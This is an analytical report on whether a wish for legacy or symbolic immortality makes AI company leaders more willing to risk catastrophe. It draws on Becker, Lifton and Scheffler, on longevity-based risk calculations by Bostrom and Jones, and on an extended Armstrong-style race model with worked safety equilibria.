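# Legacy, symbolic immortality and risk-taking by AI developers

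## The claim that some AI leaders have less to fear from catastrophe

In November 2025, Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist and co-founder of the nonprofit Center for Humane Technology, suggested why companies keep building more powerful AI although their own leaders think it could end in disaster. On the podcast The Diary of a CEO (transcribed by The Singju Post, 2025), he compared AI with nuclear weapons. He said that nuclear rivals each know the other also believes everyone would lose a war, which helps them negotiate. But the head of a company whose AI wiped out humanity would die as "the one who built the digital God that replaced humanity", and Harris thinks such a person could take some pride in that.

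Besides pride, Harris's argument rests on a belief he attributes to the industry, that somebody will build such a system whatever any one company does. A person who believes this can build it without guilt, because holding back would save nobody. Harris then lists three outcomes as he thinks a leader sees them. In the best, the AI does what its builder wants, and the builder rules the world. In the next, the builder loses control, but the AI runs things tolerably well. In the worst, everybody dies. Harris grants that this ought to put anyone off, except that the builder has still made something greater than humanity. On the Making Sense podcast in April 2026, transcribed by The Singju Post (2026), he scored nuclear war as minus infinity for both sides, whereas an AI apocalypse "has your logo on it". He admitted that he did not know whose history book would record the feat.

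The claim that some AI leaders have less to fear from catastrophe is a hypothesis from a critic who wants the public to stop trusting them to change course in time. Some of his evidence is private remarks he heard second-hand, and he allows that the same leaders care about humanity "on some level". Some later events count against the hypothesis. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said AI should slow down. Amodei compared his plan with the Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers. But agreeing in public is easy, and competition, profit and resistance from the White House all make it harder to act.

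### Races and payoffs

Transformative AI means AI capable enough to change the economy and the balance of power about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Several companies are trying to build it, and many people in the industry expect whichever succeeds first to win nearly everything. They reason that an AI able to do AI research would speed up its developer's work, so a small lead could grow fast. The race is risky because testing a system for dangerous behaviour takes time, and a company that does less of it moves sooner.

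Game theorists study such situations by giving each player a payoff for each outcome, a number for how good or bad the player considers that outcome. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) sets out an early, simple model of this kind. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds its AI first. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended. Suppose one team has capability 0.6 and safety 0.9, and its rival has capability 0.5 and safety 0.7. Their scores are −0.3 and −0.2, so the weaker, less careful team wins, and the chance of disaster is 30% instead of the 10% it would have been had the other team won.

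A team in this model receives 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus the teams' "enmity" if a rival succeeds. Armstrong and his colleagues use enmity to measure how much the teams mind losing to each other. At an enmity of 0.4, a rival's success is worth 0.6. Using 0 for disaster is only a convention. But the model also makes the substantive assumption that a disaster is equally bad for a team whether it or a rival causes it, and Harris denies this.

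Most modellers have had no reason to doubt that a catastrophe would hurt all developers alike, since extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI would spare nobody and make market share worthless. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) subtracts the same cost from the developer who deploys first and the one who waits. *To regulate or not* (2019) is an exception. In its main model, only the careless players suffer when their AI fails, though a variant spreads the harm to the others. The inequality in the main model is the opposite of the one Harris describes, because it leaves the careless builder worse off than the bystanders.

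Leaders may keep building AI because they think catastrophe is unlikely or because they would mind it less than other people would, and outsiders can't always tell which. Several of them do not think it very unlikely. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Musk has put the risk as high as 20%, and that Amodei has given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", a looser phrase than extinction. These estimates don't show how bad each man thinks the outcome would be for himself.

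Tan reaches much the same contrast between nuclear weapons and AI without appealing to pride. In a nuclear standoff, a side that holds its fire keeps the peace. Let *V* be the prize for a successful first strike, *I* its cost, *π* the chance that it succeeds and *D* the damage if it fails. Striking is worthwhile only when *V* exceeds [*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*]/*π*, so the greater the damage from failure, the larger the prize needed to justify a strike. In Tan's AI race, waiting protects nobody, because a rival's failed AI kills the cautious developer too. The expected damage is the same whether a developer deploys or waits, so *D* doesn't affect the choice. AI rivals could therefore find it harder to stop than nuclear rivals did, even if they all feared extinction as much as other people do. The difference between the two cases is not, by itself, evidence that anyone wants a legacy.

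### Legacy and symbolic immortality

A legacy motive is the wish to have a lasting effect on the world, or to be remembered, after one's death. Someone who wants an impact legacy wants to make a lasting difference, which an anonymous donor to a hospital may fully achieve. A reputation legacy depends on other people remembering the dead person and thinking well of them. The distinction usually matters little, since famous deeds tend to bring both. It matters a good deal for AI, because a machine that outlived humanity would be an enormous effect with no human left to admire it. A legacy motive can also favour caution, since a founder who hopes that later generations will be grateful has a strong reason to prevent human extinction.

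Symbolic immortality is the sense of living on through something that outlasts the body, such as children, a book, a company, a nation or fame. People have this feeling while they are alive, and it may not match what happens later. Harris's difficulty about the history book therefore does not immediately refute his claim, because a leader might draw comfort today from a monument that nobody will ever see. Symbolic immortality overlaps with the legacy motive, but a person can have either without the other. A mother may feel that she will live on in her children without wanting to leave a mark on the world, while an engineer may badly want to change the world without any sense of surviving in the result. According to terror management theory, people hold off the fear of death by clinging to sources of symbolic immortality, which is one reason to think the feeling could affect behaviour.

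### Four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. AI leaders have the legacy motive, and have it strongly.
2. The motive makes catastrophe less aversive to them, at least when they are the ones who cause it.
3. Because they mind catastrophe less, they make different decisions about safety.
4. Those decisions alter the outcome of the race.

Each of these can be false while the others are true. Showing that AI leaders want to be remembered is not enough, because ambitious people in every field do. The wish has to be strong enough to partly offset their fear of their own deaths and those of their families.

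The step from wanting a legacy to fearing catastrophe less is the least obvious of the four, because the effect could run the other way. Extinction would destroy nearly everything through which people hope to live on, so a leader with a strong legacy motive might fear it more than an ordinary person does, and would then be more cautious.

A leader who minded catastrophe less might still behave no differently. Fortune (2026) quoted Harris himself on a "competitive logic" that pushes everyone to take the most shortcuts. If competition already pushes that hard, pride would add little. Similarly, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) found that human players' unsafe choices depended mainly on how the race had gone so far and who was behind, and less on their appetite for risk. Appetite for risk is not the same as indifference to catastrophe, but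 the result is a reason for caution in inferring a person's motives from their conduct in a race.

Finally, a leader's decisions may not change how the race ends, because boards, investors, governments and rivals also influence it. Models differ on how much attitudes to catastrophe matter. In Tan's model, if every leader's aversion to catastrophe were halved, whoever caused it, they would deploy at the same point as before. Only a difference between how much leaders mind causing a disaster themselves and how much they mind a rival causing one could change that point, and Harris alleges such a difference. In the two-player model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a winner who has raced causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, and the weight that players give to catastrophe determines whether they race or accept a moratorium. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the danger is low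 and hold back when it is high, and they add that firms would find restraint easier if they cared about the losses to society. By the same reasoning, leaders who saw some consolation in disaster would find restraint harder.

### Distorted by what standard

People who make this claim usually mean that the legacy motive distorts judgement, which implies a standard that the judgement departs from. One standard is the leader's own considered interests, meaning what they would choose after thinking calmly about dying, along with everyone they love, for a legacy that nobody would be left to remember. The other is the interests of everyone the decision affects. Tan uses a version of the second standard, comparing two developers with a planner who looks after both. Each developer counts only its own loss, *D*, while the planner counts 2*D*, so both developers deploy too early even without a legacy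 motive.

The two standards can conflict. A leader who has reflected for years and sincerely judges that the achievement is worth the risk has made no mistake by his own standard, but he has still gambled with the lives of several billion people who never agreed to it. Another leader might release a system in a moment of vanity, against her own deeper wishes, and do no harm because a rival would have released the same system a week later. Anyone who alleges a distortion should therefore say which standard they mean. The interests of everyone matter more for public policy, but evidence about self-deception is mainly relevant to the leader's own standard.

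### Motives that resemble it

Several other motives could make a person race, and Harris mentions most of them himself:

- Money: the first company to automate most human work could earn trillions.
- Power: whoever controls such a system would have the upper hand in business, politics and war.
- Curiosity: some builders want to meet a mind greater than any human one.
- A longer life: some hope that AI will cure ageing in time for them.
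- The successor view: the replacement of humans by AI could be acceptable or good.
- The belief that one is the safest developer: if somebody must build it, better the careful than the careless.

A leader who wants money, power or a longer life has more to lose from catastrophe than most people, because none of these is of any use to the dead. Curiosity is closer to legacy as a motive, and the two are easy to confuse. Harris quotes Musk as saying that he would rather be around to see it happen, and interprets this as a wish to have "my god be the thing that took over". But the remark, as Harris quotes it, is about watching, which does not require having built anything.

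According to Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (2024), the Google co-founder Larry Page has called superintelligent AI the next step in evolution, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that "we should not resist succession". People who think this way may mind human extinction less, no matter who causes it. That gives them no special reason to build superintelligent AI first, unless they also think their own AI would be a better successor than a rival's.

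The belief that one is the safest developer is the most direct challenge to the legacy explanation, because a leader who holds it races harder the more he fears catastrophe. Tan calls this extra pull a "saviour premium" and sets it equal to the damage from a disaster multiplied by the difference between the leader's own chance of building a safe AI and the rival's. If the damage is 100 and the chances are 0.9 and 0.7, the premium is 20, and if the damage doubles, the premium rises to 40. Amodei describes Anthropic's purpose as a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. He also gives a reason for urgency that has nothing to do with fame, which is that his father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later.

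The legacy motive is distinguished by a narrow prediction that the same extinction should seem less bad to a leader if his own company caused it than if a competitor did. Chief executives are unlikely to answer candidly if asked about this, so the evidence is indirect, and different kinds of evidence bear on different steps in the argument. What AI leaders have said and done can suggest whether they strongly want a legacy, although people who explain themselves in public tend to pick flattering motives. Experiments in which psychologists remind people of death or ask them to think about future generations bear on whether wanting a legacy makes catastrophe less aversive or more. Laboratory races and the records of executives, heads of government and the scientists who built the first atomic bombs bear on whether the wish affects actual decisions. Race models bear only on the last step, because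 they can show what would follow if some leaders feared catastrophe less than others, but not whether any do.

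## Whether a legacy can survive the people who would remember it

A legacy can soften the fear of catastrophe only if people treat it as a partial substitute for staying alive. In *The Denial of Death* (1973), the book from which terror management theory grew, the American anthropologist Ernest Becker argued that they do. He thought that people know their bodies will die, so they put their hopes in a symbolic self, made up of their name, reputation and work. In his account, every culture sets standards that let its members feel they count for something lasting, and he called the effort to meet them heroism. Each person's own form of heroism is an "immortality project", which might be a family business, a religious vocation or a scientific discovery. Becker blamed such projects for much of the world's violence, because people who draw their sense of permanence from one faith or nation feel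 threatened by people who belong to another.

Becker's theory is of limited use here because it applies to everybody. If most human striving is a defence against death, the founder of an AI company is no more driven by that defence than anyone else, and the theory does not imply that he fears extinction less. Becker's heroes also depend on other people, since they measure themselves by standards they share with the rest of their culture. Psychologists have tested his ideas in experiments that remind people of death.

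Robert Jay Lifton, an American psychiatrist who wrote about the survivors of Hiroshima, was more specific about what people hope to live on through. Lifton (1970) describes five forms, or modes, that the sense of immortality can take:

- The biological mode is living on through one's children and their descendants. Kearl, in the encyclopedia article *Immortality, Symbolic*, extends it to a tribe, a culture or a nation.
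- The theological mode is belief in a life after death, or in some other spiritual victory over it.
- The creative mode is living on through works and influences that outlast the body.
- The natural mode is identification with nature, which seems to go on without end.
- The experiential mode is a state so intense that time and death seem to vanish for a while, as mystics report.

These modes don't all depend on the survival of humanity. A believer can expect heaven whether or not anyone is left on earth, a mystic's experience doesn't depend on what happens afterwards, and forests might outlive the human race. The biological mode fails completely if everybody dies. The creative mode, which an AI developer would mainly rely on, is less clear, because a machine may go on working without its makers even though a poem is of little use without readers.

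### Fame without an audience

The main objection to Harris's claim is that fame needs an audience. If AI kills everyone, a leader who longs for a place in history loses that as well as his life, because nobody will be left to remember him. So he has more to fear from extinction than a leader who loves life equally but doesn't care about fame, and he ought to take more care. This applies most strongly to people who are already famous. They will appear in the history books whether or not their company wins the race, so winning would only add to renown that extinction would erase.

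Lifton similarly suggested in 1970 that nuclear weapons undermined the existing modes of symbolic immortality without clearly offering new ones. In *Images of Nuclear War and Human Destruction* (1987), he pointed out that people take out life insurance and make wills because they can picture a human world that continues without them, where their contributions still have some effect. That, he wrote, is "very different from there being no human world at all".

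In *The Afterlife*, the lectures behind his book *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012) explains why people need others to live after them. He uses "afterlife" to mean the survival of other people after one's own death. He asks his listeners to suppose that they will live a normal lifespan, but that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after they die. Scheffler expects that most would feel deep dismay and lose interest in much of what they now do, even though the asteroid would not shorten their own lives. His main example is cancer research, where a cure may be a long way off and its value lies in sparing many people over a long time. Researchers work happily on a cure although they may die before anyone finds it, but he doubts that they would carry on as before if they knew that everybody else would soon die too.

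Some of this dismay is grief for particular people, such as one's children. To exclude this grief, Scheffler uses P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which humans have become infertile and the last generation is growing old, but nobody has to die early. He still finds it plausible that apathy and despair would spread, and that people would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities. He calls this assumption the afterlife conjecture. He concludes from it that, in some respects, the birth of strangers matters more to people than their own survival, because nobody regards it as a world emergency that everyone now alive will die fairly soon, whereas people in the infertile world would regard the absence of new people as a catastrophe.

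Most legacies are projects of the kinds Scheffler expects to suffer, such as work for an imagined future audience, the upkeep of a tradition, and service to a nation or community. He also discusses the wish to be remembered. Someone who expects her friends to outlive her can think of the future as a party she had to leave early, and the asteroid takes this comfort away. Scheffler argues only that many people wish to be remembered and are not mistaken to do so, not that the wish is rational.

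Scheffler himself says that all of this is conjecture about how people would react, and he claims to speak only for those who share his attitudes. In James's novel, some characters escape the general gloom because they lack imagination, and others because of an "egotism so powerful that no external catastrophe can prevail against it". Harris in effect alleges that some AI leaders belong with these egotists. Scheffler makes a partial exception for games. A Monopoly player who wants to put up a hotel need not find the ambition pointless on hearing that humanity will soon die out, because the hotel never mattered outside the game. An AI leader who mainly wants to beat his rivals may be playing a game in this sense, though that would be a competitive motive and not a wish for a legacy.

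Scheffler's cases also differ from the one AI leaders face because doom is certain in both of his. A leader who puts the risk at 20% can still see a point in working for the 80% chance that humanity survives. The argument implies that a person with normal attachments should find extinction very bad, but it does not settle whether he would risk it for a large enough prize.

Lifton suggests that someone might also escape the objection by failing to picture extinction at all. He thought the mind has no experience from which to imagine nothingness. He described people on the fringe of American politics and religion who dreamed of a new Adam and Eve repopulating the earth after a nuclear war and improving on their predecessors. An AI developer who takes comfort in being the man who ended human history may similarly be picturing a historian who writes this down. If so, he has made a mistake by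 the standard of his own interests, and thinking carefully about an empty world might correct it.

### Achievement that nobody sees

A defender of Harris's claim can reply that someone who wants an impact legacy doesn't need an audience. If people would mind the asteroid, as Scheffler thinks, they care about things they will never experience. So an event after a person's death can matter to them, and perhaps an achievement without witnesses can too. Scheffler thinks it implausible that cancer research would keep its value in a dying world, but he sees some appeal in the idea that intellectual work would. Kearl mentions a spacecraft that has left the solar system and will fly on after the sun has died. Its engineers could take satisfaction in that without supposing that anyone will find it.

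But people who want an impact legacy usually want a good one. The anonymous donor to a hospital wants patients to get well, and would take no comfort from doing equally great harm. A leader would find extinction consoling only if he valued the size of his effect on the world, good or bad, or admired the machine so much that its existence made up for the loss of everyone he knew. Some people may feel this way, but a general wish to make a difference is not evidence that they do.

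The reply also fits badly with another part of Harris's argument. The leaders he describes excuse themselves by saying that somebody will build the dangerous system whatever they do. Suppose one company's AI destroys humanity in March, and a rival's would have done so in April. If the first company's founder is right that it would have happened anyway, he has changed history by only a month, and most of his impact is gone along with his guilt. He can still say that he did it and his rival did not, but this is a claim to credit, and credit normally has to come from someone else. To claim a large impact, he would have to suppose that his AI would go on to do something worthwhile that the rival's would not. He would then be relying on what comes after humanity, as people who hold the successor view do.

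### AI as heir or audience

Richard Sutton has said that people should not resist succession. Jacobin also reported that in 2015 he asked an audience to suppose that everything fails and AI kills everyone, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life. It is less certain what Larry Page thinks, because his views are known mostly from other people's accounts. He has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist" and sentimental nonsense.

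If AI systems can take humanity's place, they might provide the heirs or audience that Scheffler's infertile world lacks. Heirs would continue what a leader cared about, and an audience would remember him. An AI would have to do more than survive to fill either role. An heir needs goals that the leader would consider worthwhile, and an AI that killed everyone against its builder's wishes would have rejected one of the most important, keeping people alive. An audience has to care about the leader, so an archive of his speeches in a data centre would not be enough if no conscious being ever consulted it.

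Scheffler considers a similar case in a footnote. He imagines that humans are about to disappear and that a new species of nonhuman persons will suddenly take their place. He allows that this "might provide some consolation", depending on what the new species was like and how its history was related to ours. He doubts that it would seem as good as human survival, partly because people would find it hard to feel at home in that future, even in imagination. The condition about history may favour AI, because developers train their systems on an enormous quantity of human writing, and a civilisation of AIs would therefore owe more to humanity than a species that arose by chance. Even so, Scheffler offers only partial consolation, and only if the catastrophe leaves behind something like a person.

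A more radical version of the successor view holds that AIs could be better than heirs, because there might be vastly more of them and they might be much happier than humans. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, attacked this idea in September 2026 in *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026). He warned that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to create it. Utilitarians judge actions by the total well-being that results, whoever enjoys it, so one who was sure that such a future would follow might accept the end of humanity to bring it about.

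The danger Hendrycks describes does not come from vanity. A consistent utilitarian, like others who hold the successor view, would not need her own company to win the race. She would also have a strong reason to be careful, since an AI that escapes its makers' control could just as well fill the universe with misery or unfeeling machinery. Wanting AI descendants of one's own is closer to the legacy motive. It resembles Lifton's biological mode, in which parents hope that their own children, and not just someone's, will survive them. A leader who wanted such descendants could fear extinction less if his own AI caused it, as Harris's claim requires, but he would still have to believe that an AI that had turned on humanity was worth having as a child.

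### Disasters with survivors

Another answer to the objection is that many disasters would leave people to remember them. People might live on under an AI that they could no longer control, or an AI-designed disease might kill a billion people and spare the rest. The survivors would remember whoever was responsible, and hate him. A leader who wants people to think well of him therefore has a strong reason to avoid such disasters, and more reason than someone who doesn't care what others think. In a race model, dread of infamy acts as an extra penalty for the player who causes the disaster.

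A few people would rather be hated than forgotten. Kearl gives the examples of John Hinckley, who tried to kill President Reagan, and the two students who murdered their schoolmates at Columbine High School in 1999. One of the students predicted in a video that film directors would fight over their story. But these people had achieved little that anyone would remember, whereas the head of a leading AI company already has a more comfortable kind of fame. People who want infamy also need others to survive and remember them, just as the Columbine killers needed directors to film their story.

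Someone who feared only infamy would prefer a disaster that killed everyone to one that killed half of humanity, because nobody would be left to blame him. Few people can be that single-minded, and anyone who also values his own life or his family's lives has a strong reason not to share that preference. Still, fear of infamy protects mainly against disasters that leave survivors and does little to prevent extinction, which is the outcome Harris has in mind.

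The table compares leaders who want different kinds of legacy with a leader who has no such wish, assuming that the leader's own company causes the catastrophe. "Raises" means that the wish makes the leader more averse to the catastrophe.

| What the leader wants | Everyone dies and no AI civilisation follows | Everyone dies and an AI civilisation follows | People survive, but many die or they lose control |
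|---|---|---|---|
| People to remember him well | Raises: nobody remembers him | Raises, unless he accepts AIs as an audience | Raises: survivors hate him |
| To have done lasting good for people | Raises | Raises | Raises |
| His family, community or nation to live on | Raises | Raises | Raises, by an amount that depends on who survives |
| Worthy heirs, human or not | Raises | Lowers, if he thinks the AIs worthy | Depends on the AI and on how people live |
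| The largest possible effect, good or bad | Lowers | Lowers | Lowers |
| Fame at any price | Raises: nobody remembers him | Raises, unless he accepts AIs as an audience | Lowers |

The most common reasons for wanting a legacy are probably those in the first three rows, and they all make a catastrophe worse for the person who holds them. So the claim that AI leaders have less to fear is true only if they want something less common, such as having an enormous effect whether or not it does any good, or leaving AIs as their heirs. Some people in the industry do accept AIs as heirs, so the claim isn't absurd. But evidence that a leader wants to be remembered as a benefactor counts against it.

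### Wanting to live longer

People who hope that AI will cure ageing want to survive literally. Lifton distinguished literal from symbolic immortality and counted cryonics, the freezing of bodies in the hope of reviving them later, as literal. A person who wants to live much longer may accept a lot of risk and still find no consolation in catastrophe.

Suppose someone can expect *L* more years of life without transformative AI and *S* more years if it succeeds, and that everyone dies immediately if it fails. If the risk of failure is *p*, launching the AI gives that person (1 − *p*)*S* years on average, which is more than *L* when *p* is below 1 − *L*/*S*. If *S* is 150, a person who would otherwise have 25 years left gains on average at any risk below 1 − 25/150, or about 83%. A person with 60 years left gains on average at any risk below 60%.

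These limits are high because they rest on generous assumptions: success comes immediately, the treatments reach the person in question, medicine would not otherwise improve, and the only alternative is never to launch. The person is also assumed to care only about how many years he himself lives, to value a year in the next century as much as next year, and not to mind gambling. Small changes to these assumptions make a large difference. If he discounts the future at 3% a year, so that each year is worth about 3% less to him than the one before, the limits fall from 83% to 47% for the person with 25 years left, and from 60% to 16% for the person with 60.

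*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) starts from the same calculation. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on existential risk, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. He assumes that the average living person has 40 years left, and that success would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then live about 1,400 more years on average if the launch succeeded, so launching would increase life expectancy as long as the risk of it killing everyone was below 97%. His general formula also accounts for changes in quality of life. Launching at once is better than never launching when the risk is below 1 − (*q*₀*m*₁)/(*q*₁*m*₀), where *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after, and *q*₀ and *q*₁ are the quality of life before and after. If AI raised life expectancy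 only from 40 years to 60, with no change in quality, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom then refines the model by letting people discount the future and value each additional year somewhat less than the last. To model the declining value of extra years, he uses a figure from health economics, 0.26 on a standard scale of risk aversion. This figure would lower the limits in the earlier example to about 73% and 49%, without discounting.

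Even when the risk is below the limit, waiting may be better than launching straight away. Suppose the person with 25 years left faces a 20% risk now or a 10% risk in two years, with about a 4% chance each year of dying from other causes. Launching now gives him 120 years on average, while waiting gives him about 127. Bostrom finds that for many settings the best plan is to reach the necessary capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, often for months or a few years. A race tends to discourage such a pause, because a leader who pauses may lose.

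Bostrom deliberately counts only the interests of people who already exist, and he warns in the forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that a complete judgement would have to include other important factors. If Scheffler is right, one of these is existing people's own wish for humanity to continue. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström offers some support for this. He gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, so by the simple calculation he would gain from a fairly risky launch, but he calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances.

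The economist Charles Jones, looking first at money, reached more cautious results. In the basic model of *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% yearly risk of extinction. How much of that risk society should accept depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly (log utility), society should use the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption about 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it loses value faster (a risk aversion of 2), society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not start at all, even with log utility. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance for existential risk when risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

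On this reasoning, wealth should make AI leaders more careful. Jones values a year of life for the average American at six years' worth of consumption, so 10% growth is worth a yearly risk of death of up to about 1.7%. For someone who consumes a hundred times as much, the same formula with a risk aversion of 2 gives almost 700 years' worth of their own consumption, so they should accept a yearly risk of only up to about 0.014% for the same growth.

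The prospect of longer life raises the risk people will accept, because extra years don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, quotes Jones as saying that halving mortality raises the acceptable risk from 4% "to 25 percent or even more". *Modifying Jones AI Dilemma Model* explains that this assumes the yearly death rate falls from 1% to 0.5%, which corresponds to a lifespan of 200 years. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish people who value their own survival should accept bigger gambles than would be right for humanity as a whole. Even a leader with no desire for a legacy could therefore take risks that others would reject, and the temptation would grow as he got older or fell ill.

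The wish for a longer life and the wish for a legacy can both make a leader hurry. But a leader who wants to live longer would benefit as much from a cure found by a rival's AI as from one found by his own, so he should be glad to let a safer competitor go first. An effective anti-ageing drug developed without advanced AI should also make him more patient, because he would have more time to wait for a safer system. A leader who wants to be the one who builds advanced AI would have no such reason to slow down.

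## A race model in which disaster has its consolations

If some leaders would take comfort in having caused a disaster themselves, how much less careful this would make them depends partly on the race they are in. The race model that Armstrong and colleagues published in *AI and Society* in 2016 is simple enough to work out the effect by hand. They noted that its lessons depend on the results holding up in more realistic models.

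### The original race

Each of *n* teams has a random capability *c*, with every value between 0 and an upper limit *μ* equally likely. The team with the highest capability minus safety (*c* − *s*) wins, and the winner's *s* is also the probability that its AI works. A team's utility is 1 if it succeeds, 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* is enmity, and 0 if there is a disaster.

The limit *μ* measures how much ability matters compared with skipping precautions. If *μ* is 0.8, the least capable team possible can beat the most capable one by taking no precautions, which gives it a score of 0, if the most capable team takes all of them and scores −0.2. If *μ* is 5, the more capable team usually wins regardless of what precautions either team takes.

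In the simplest version of the model, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and his colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. All the teams are in the same position, so the natural solution is a Nash equilibrium in which they all choose the same safety level and none would gain by changing its level alone. Each of the *n* teams then wins with probability 1/*n*.

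To find that level, suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, *ε*. This has two effects:

- The team now beats any rival that would have finished just ahead of it, which raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*. Winning is worth *s* to it and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), so each extra win brings a gain of *se*. The total benefit is *ε* × *se*/*μ*.
- In the cases where it would have won anyway, which have probability 1/*n*, its AI is now less likely to work. This costs it *ε*/*n*.

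At the equilibrium the benefit and the cost are equal, so *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, and therefore

*s* = *μ*/(*en*).

If this is more than 1, the teams take every precaution and there is no risk. With two teams, an enmity of 0.5 and a *μ* of 0.8, safety is 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20%. Raising the enmity to 1 cuts safety to 0.4, and adding three teams instead cuts it to 0.32.

### What the teams know

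If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', the equilibrium safety level is *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to a maximum of 1. In the two-team example, each team's safety is two-thirds of its capability. A team that knows it is weak takes few precautions, so a stronger team must also take fewer to stay ahead. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 64%.

If everyone's capability is public, the teams' choices depend on the gap *Δ* between the best team and the runner-up. If the leader chooses a safety level *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by lowering its own safety to *s* − *Δ*, which would also be its chance of success. If it accepts defeat, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). The two options are equally good for the runner-up when *s* = *Δ*/*e*, so this is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake it. At an enmity of 0.5, a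 leader who is ahead by 0.1 can choose a safety level of only 0.2, while one who is ahead by 0.5 can take every precaution. Averaged over all the possible gaps, the chance of disaster in the example is 49%.

So information makes this race more dangerous, and private information is more dangerous than public. That order reverses if *μ* is 2 instead of 0.8. The risk is then zero when nobody knows anything, 19% with private information and 23% with public information. When ability matters more, a race between two weak teams is less likely, and close races become the main danger.

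### Changing the zero

Harris's claim is about the assumption that every team assigns a disaster a utility of 0, whoever causes it. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) start from the same assumption in a model of rival states, and say that setting fire to the atmosphere would certainly be equally bad for all of them.

They then partly relax it by letting some states mind disaster less than others, and suggest that autocracies might mind it less than democracies. On average, the race is at least as safe when states mind disaster more, and a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. But how much a state minds a disaster still doesn't depend on who caused it. The extension below, which is original to this report, adds that dependence to the model of Armstrong and his colleagues.

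Begin with teams that mind every disaster a little less. Let each of them give a disaster a utility of *d* instead of 0, whoever causes it. The benefit of lowering safety is the same as before, because *d* enters equally into winning and losing. The cost is smaller, because a failure now takes the team from 1 down to *d* and not all the way to 0. The condition becomes *se*/*μ* = (1 − *d*)/*n*, so

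*s* = *μ*(1 − *d*)/(*en*).

This is the original formula with an enmity of *e*/(1 − *d*) in place of *e*. The result holds whatever the teams know, because multiplying all of a team's utilities by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, never changes its choices. If we subtract *d* from each utility and divide by 1 − *d*, disaster goes back to 0 and success to 1, and a rival's success becomes 1 − *e*/(1 − *d*). A milder disaster therefore has the same effect as greater enmity. Two companies with an enmity of 0.5 that rate disaster at 0.1 will behave like two companies with an enmity of about 0.56 that rate it at 0.

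In the example, a *d* of 0.1 raises the risk from 20% to 28%. It raises the risk from 64% to 66% with private information, and from 49% to 53% with public information.

If *d* is greater than 1 − *e*, the effective enmity is above 1, and a team would prefer a disaster to a rival's success. Armstrong and his colleagues mention teams that hate each other this much but leave them outside their paper's scope. At an enmity of 0.5, a team would prefer disaster only if it were more than half as good as winning. At an enmity of 0.95, a *d* of 0.06 is enough, so a very small consolation could lead someone who already detests his rival to prefer disaster to the rival's success.

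### A disaster of one's own

Harris alleges something narrower, which is that a leader would mind a disaster less if he caused it himself. Let two teams give a disaster of their own making a utility of *a*, and keep 0 for a disaster that the other team causes. As before, one team considers lowering its safety by *ε*:

- If it wins, it expects *s* + (1 − *s*)*a*. If it loses, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). The difference is *se* + (1 − *s*)*a*, so the benefit is *ε* × [*se* + (1 − *s*)*a*]/*μ*.
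- In the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it swaps a little success for a little disaster, at a cost of *ε*(1 − *a*)/2.

Setting these equal and solving for *s* gives

*s* = [*μ*(1 − *a*)/2 − *a*]/(*e* − *a*),

for values of *a* below *e*, and with safety again kept between 0 and 1. In the example, an *a* of 0.1 gives (0.36 − 0.1)/0.4, or 0.65. The risk of disaster is 35%, compared with 28% when the teams rate every disaster at 0.1.

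Pride in one's own disaster and general indifference both make failure less bad for the team that causes it, but pride does more harm because it also makes winning more attractive. If there is going to be a disaster, the leader would like it to be his. The extra attraction is (1 − *s*)*a*, so it grows as the race becomes more dangerous, and each team's carelessness gives the other a further reason to be careless. The table shows the chance of disaster in the example for several utilities.

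| Utility of disaster | Both teams rate every disaster this way | Both teams rate only their own disasters this way |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 12% | 10% |
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 35% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 44% | 100% |

Once *a* reaches about 0.29, both teams abandon all precautions, and disaster is certain.

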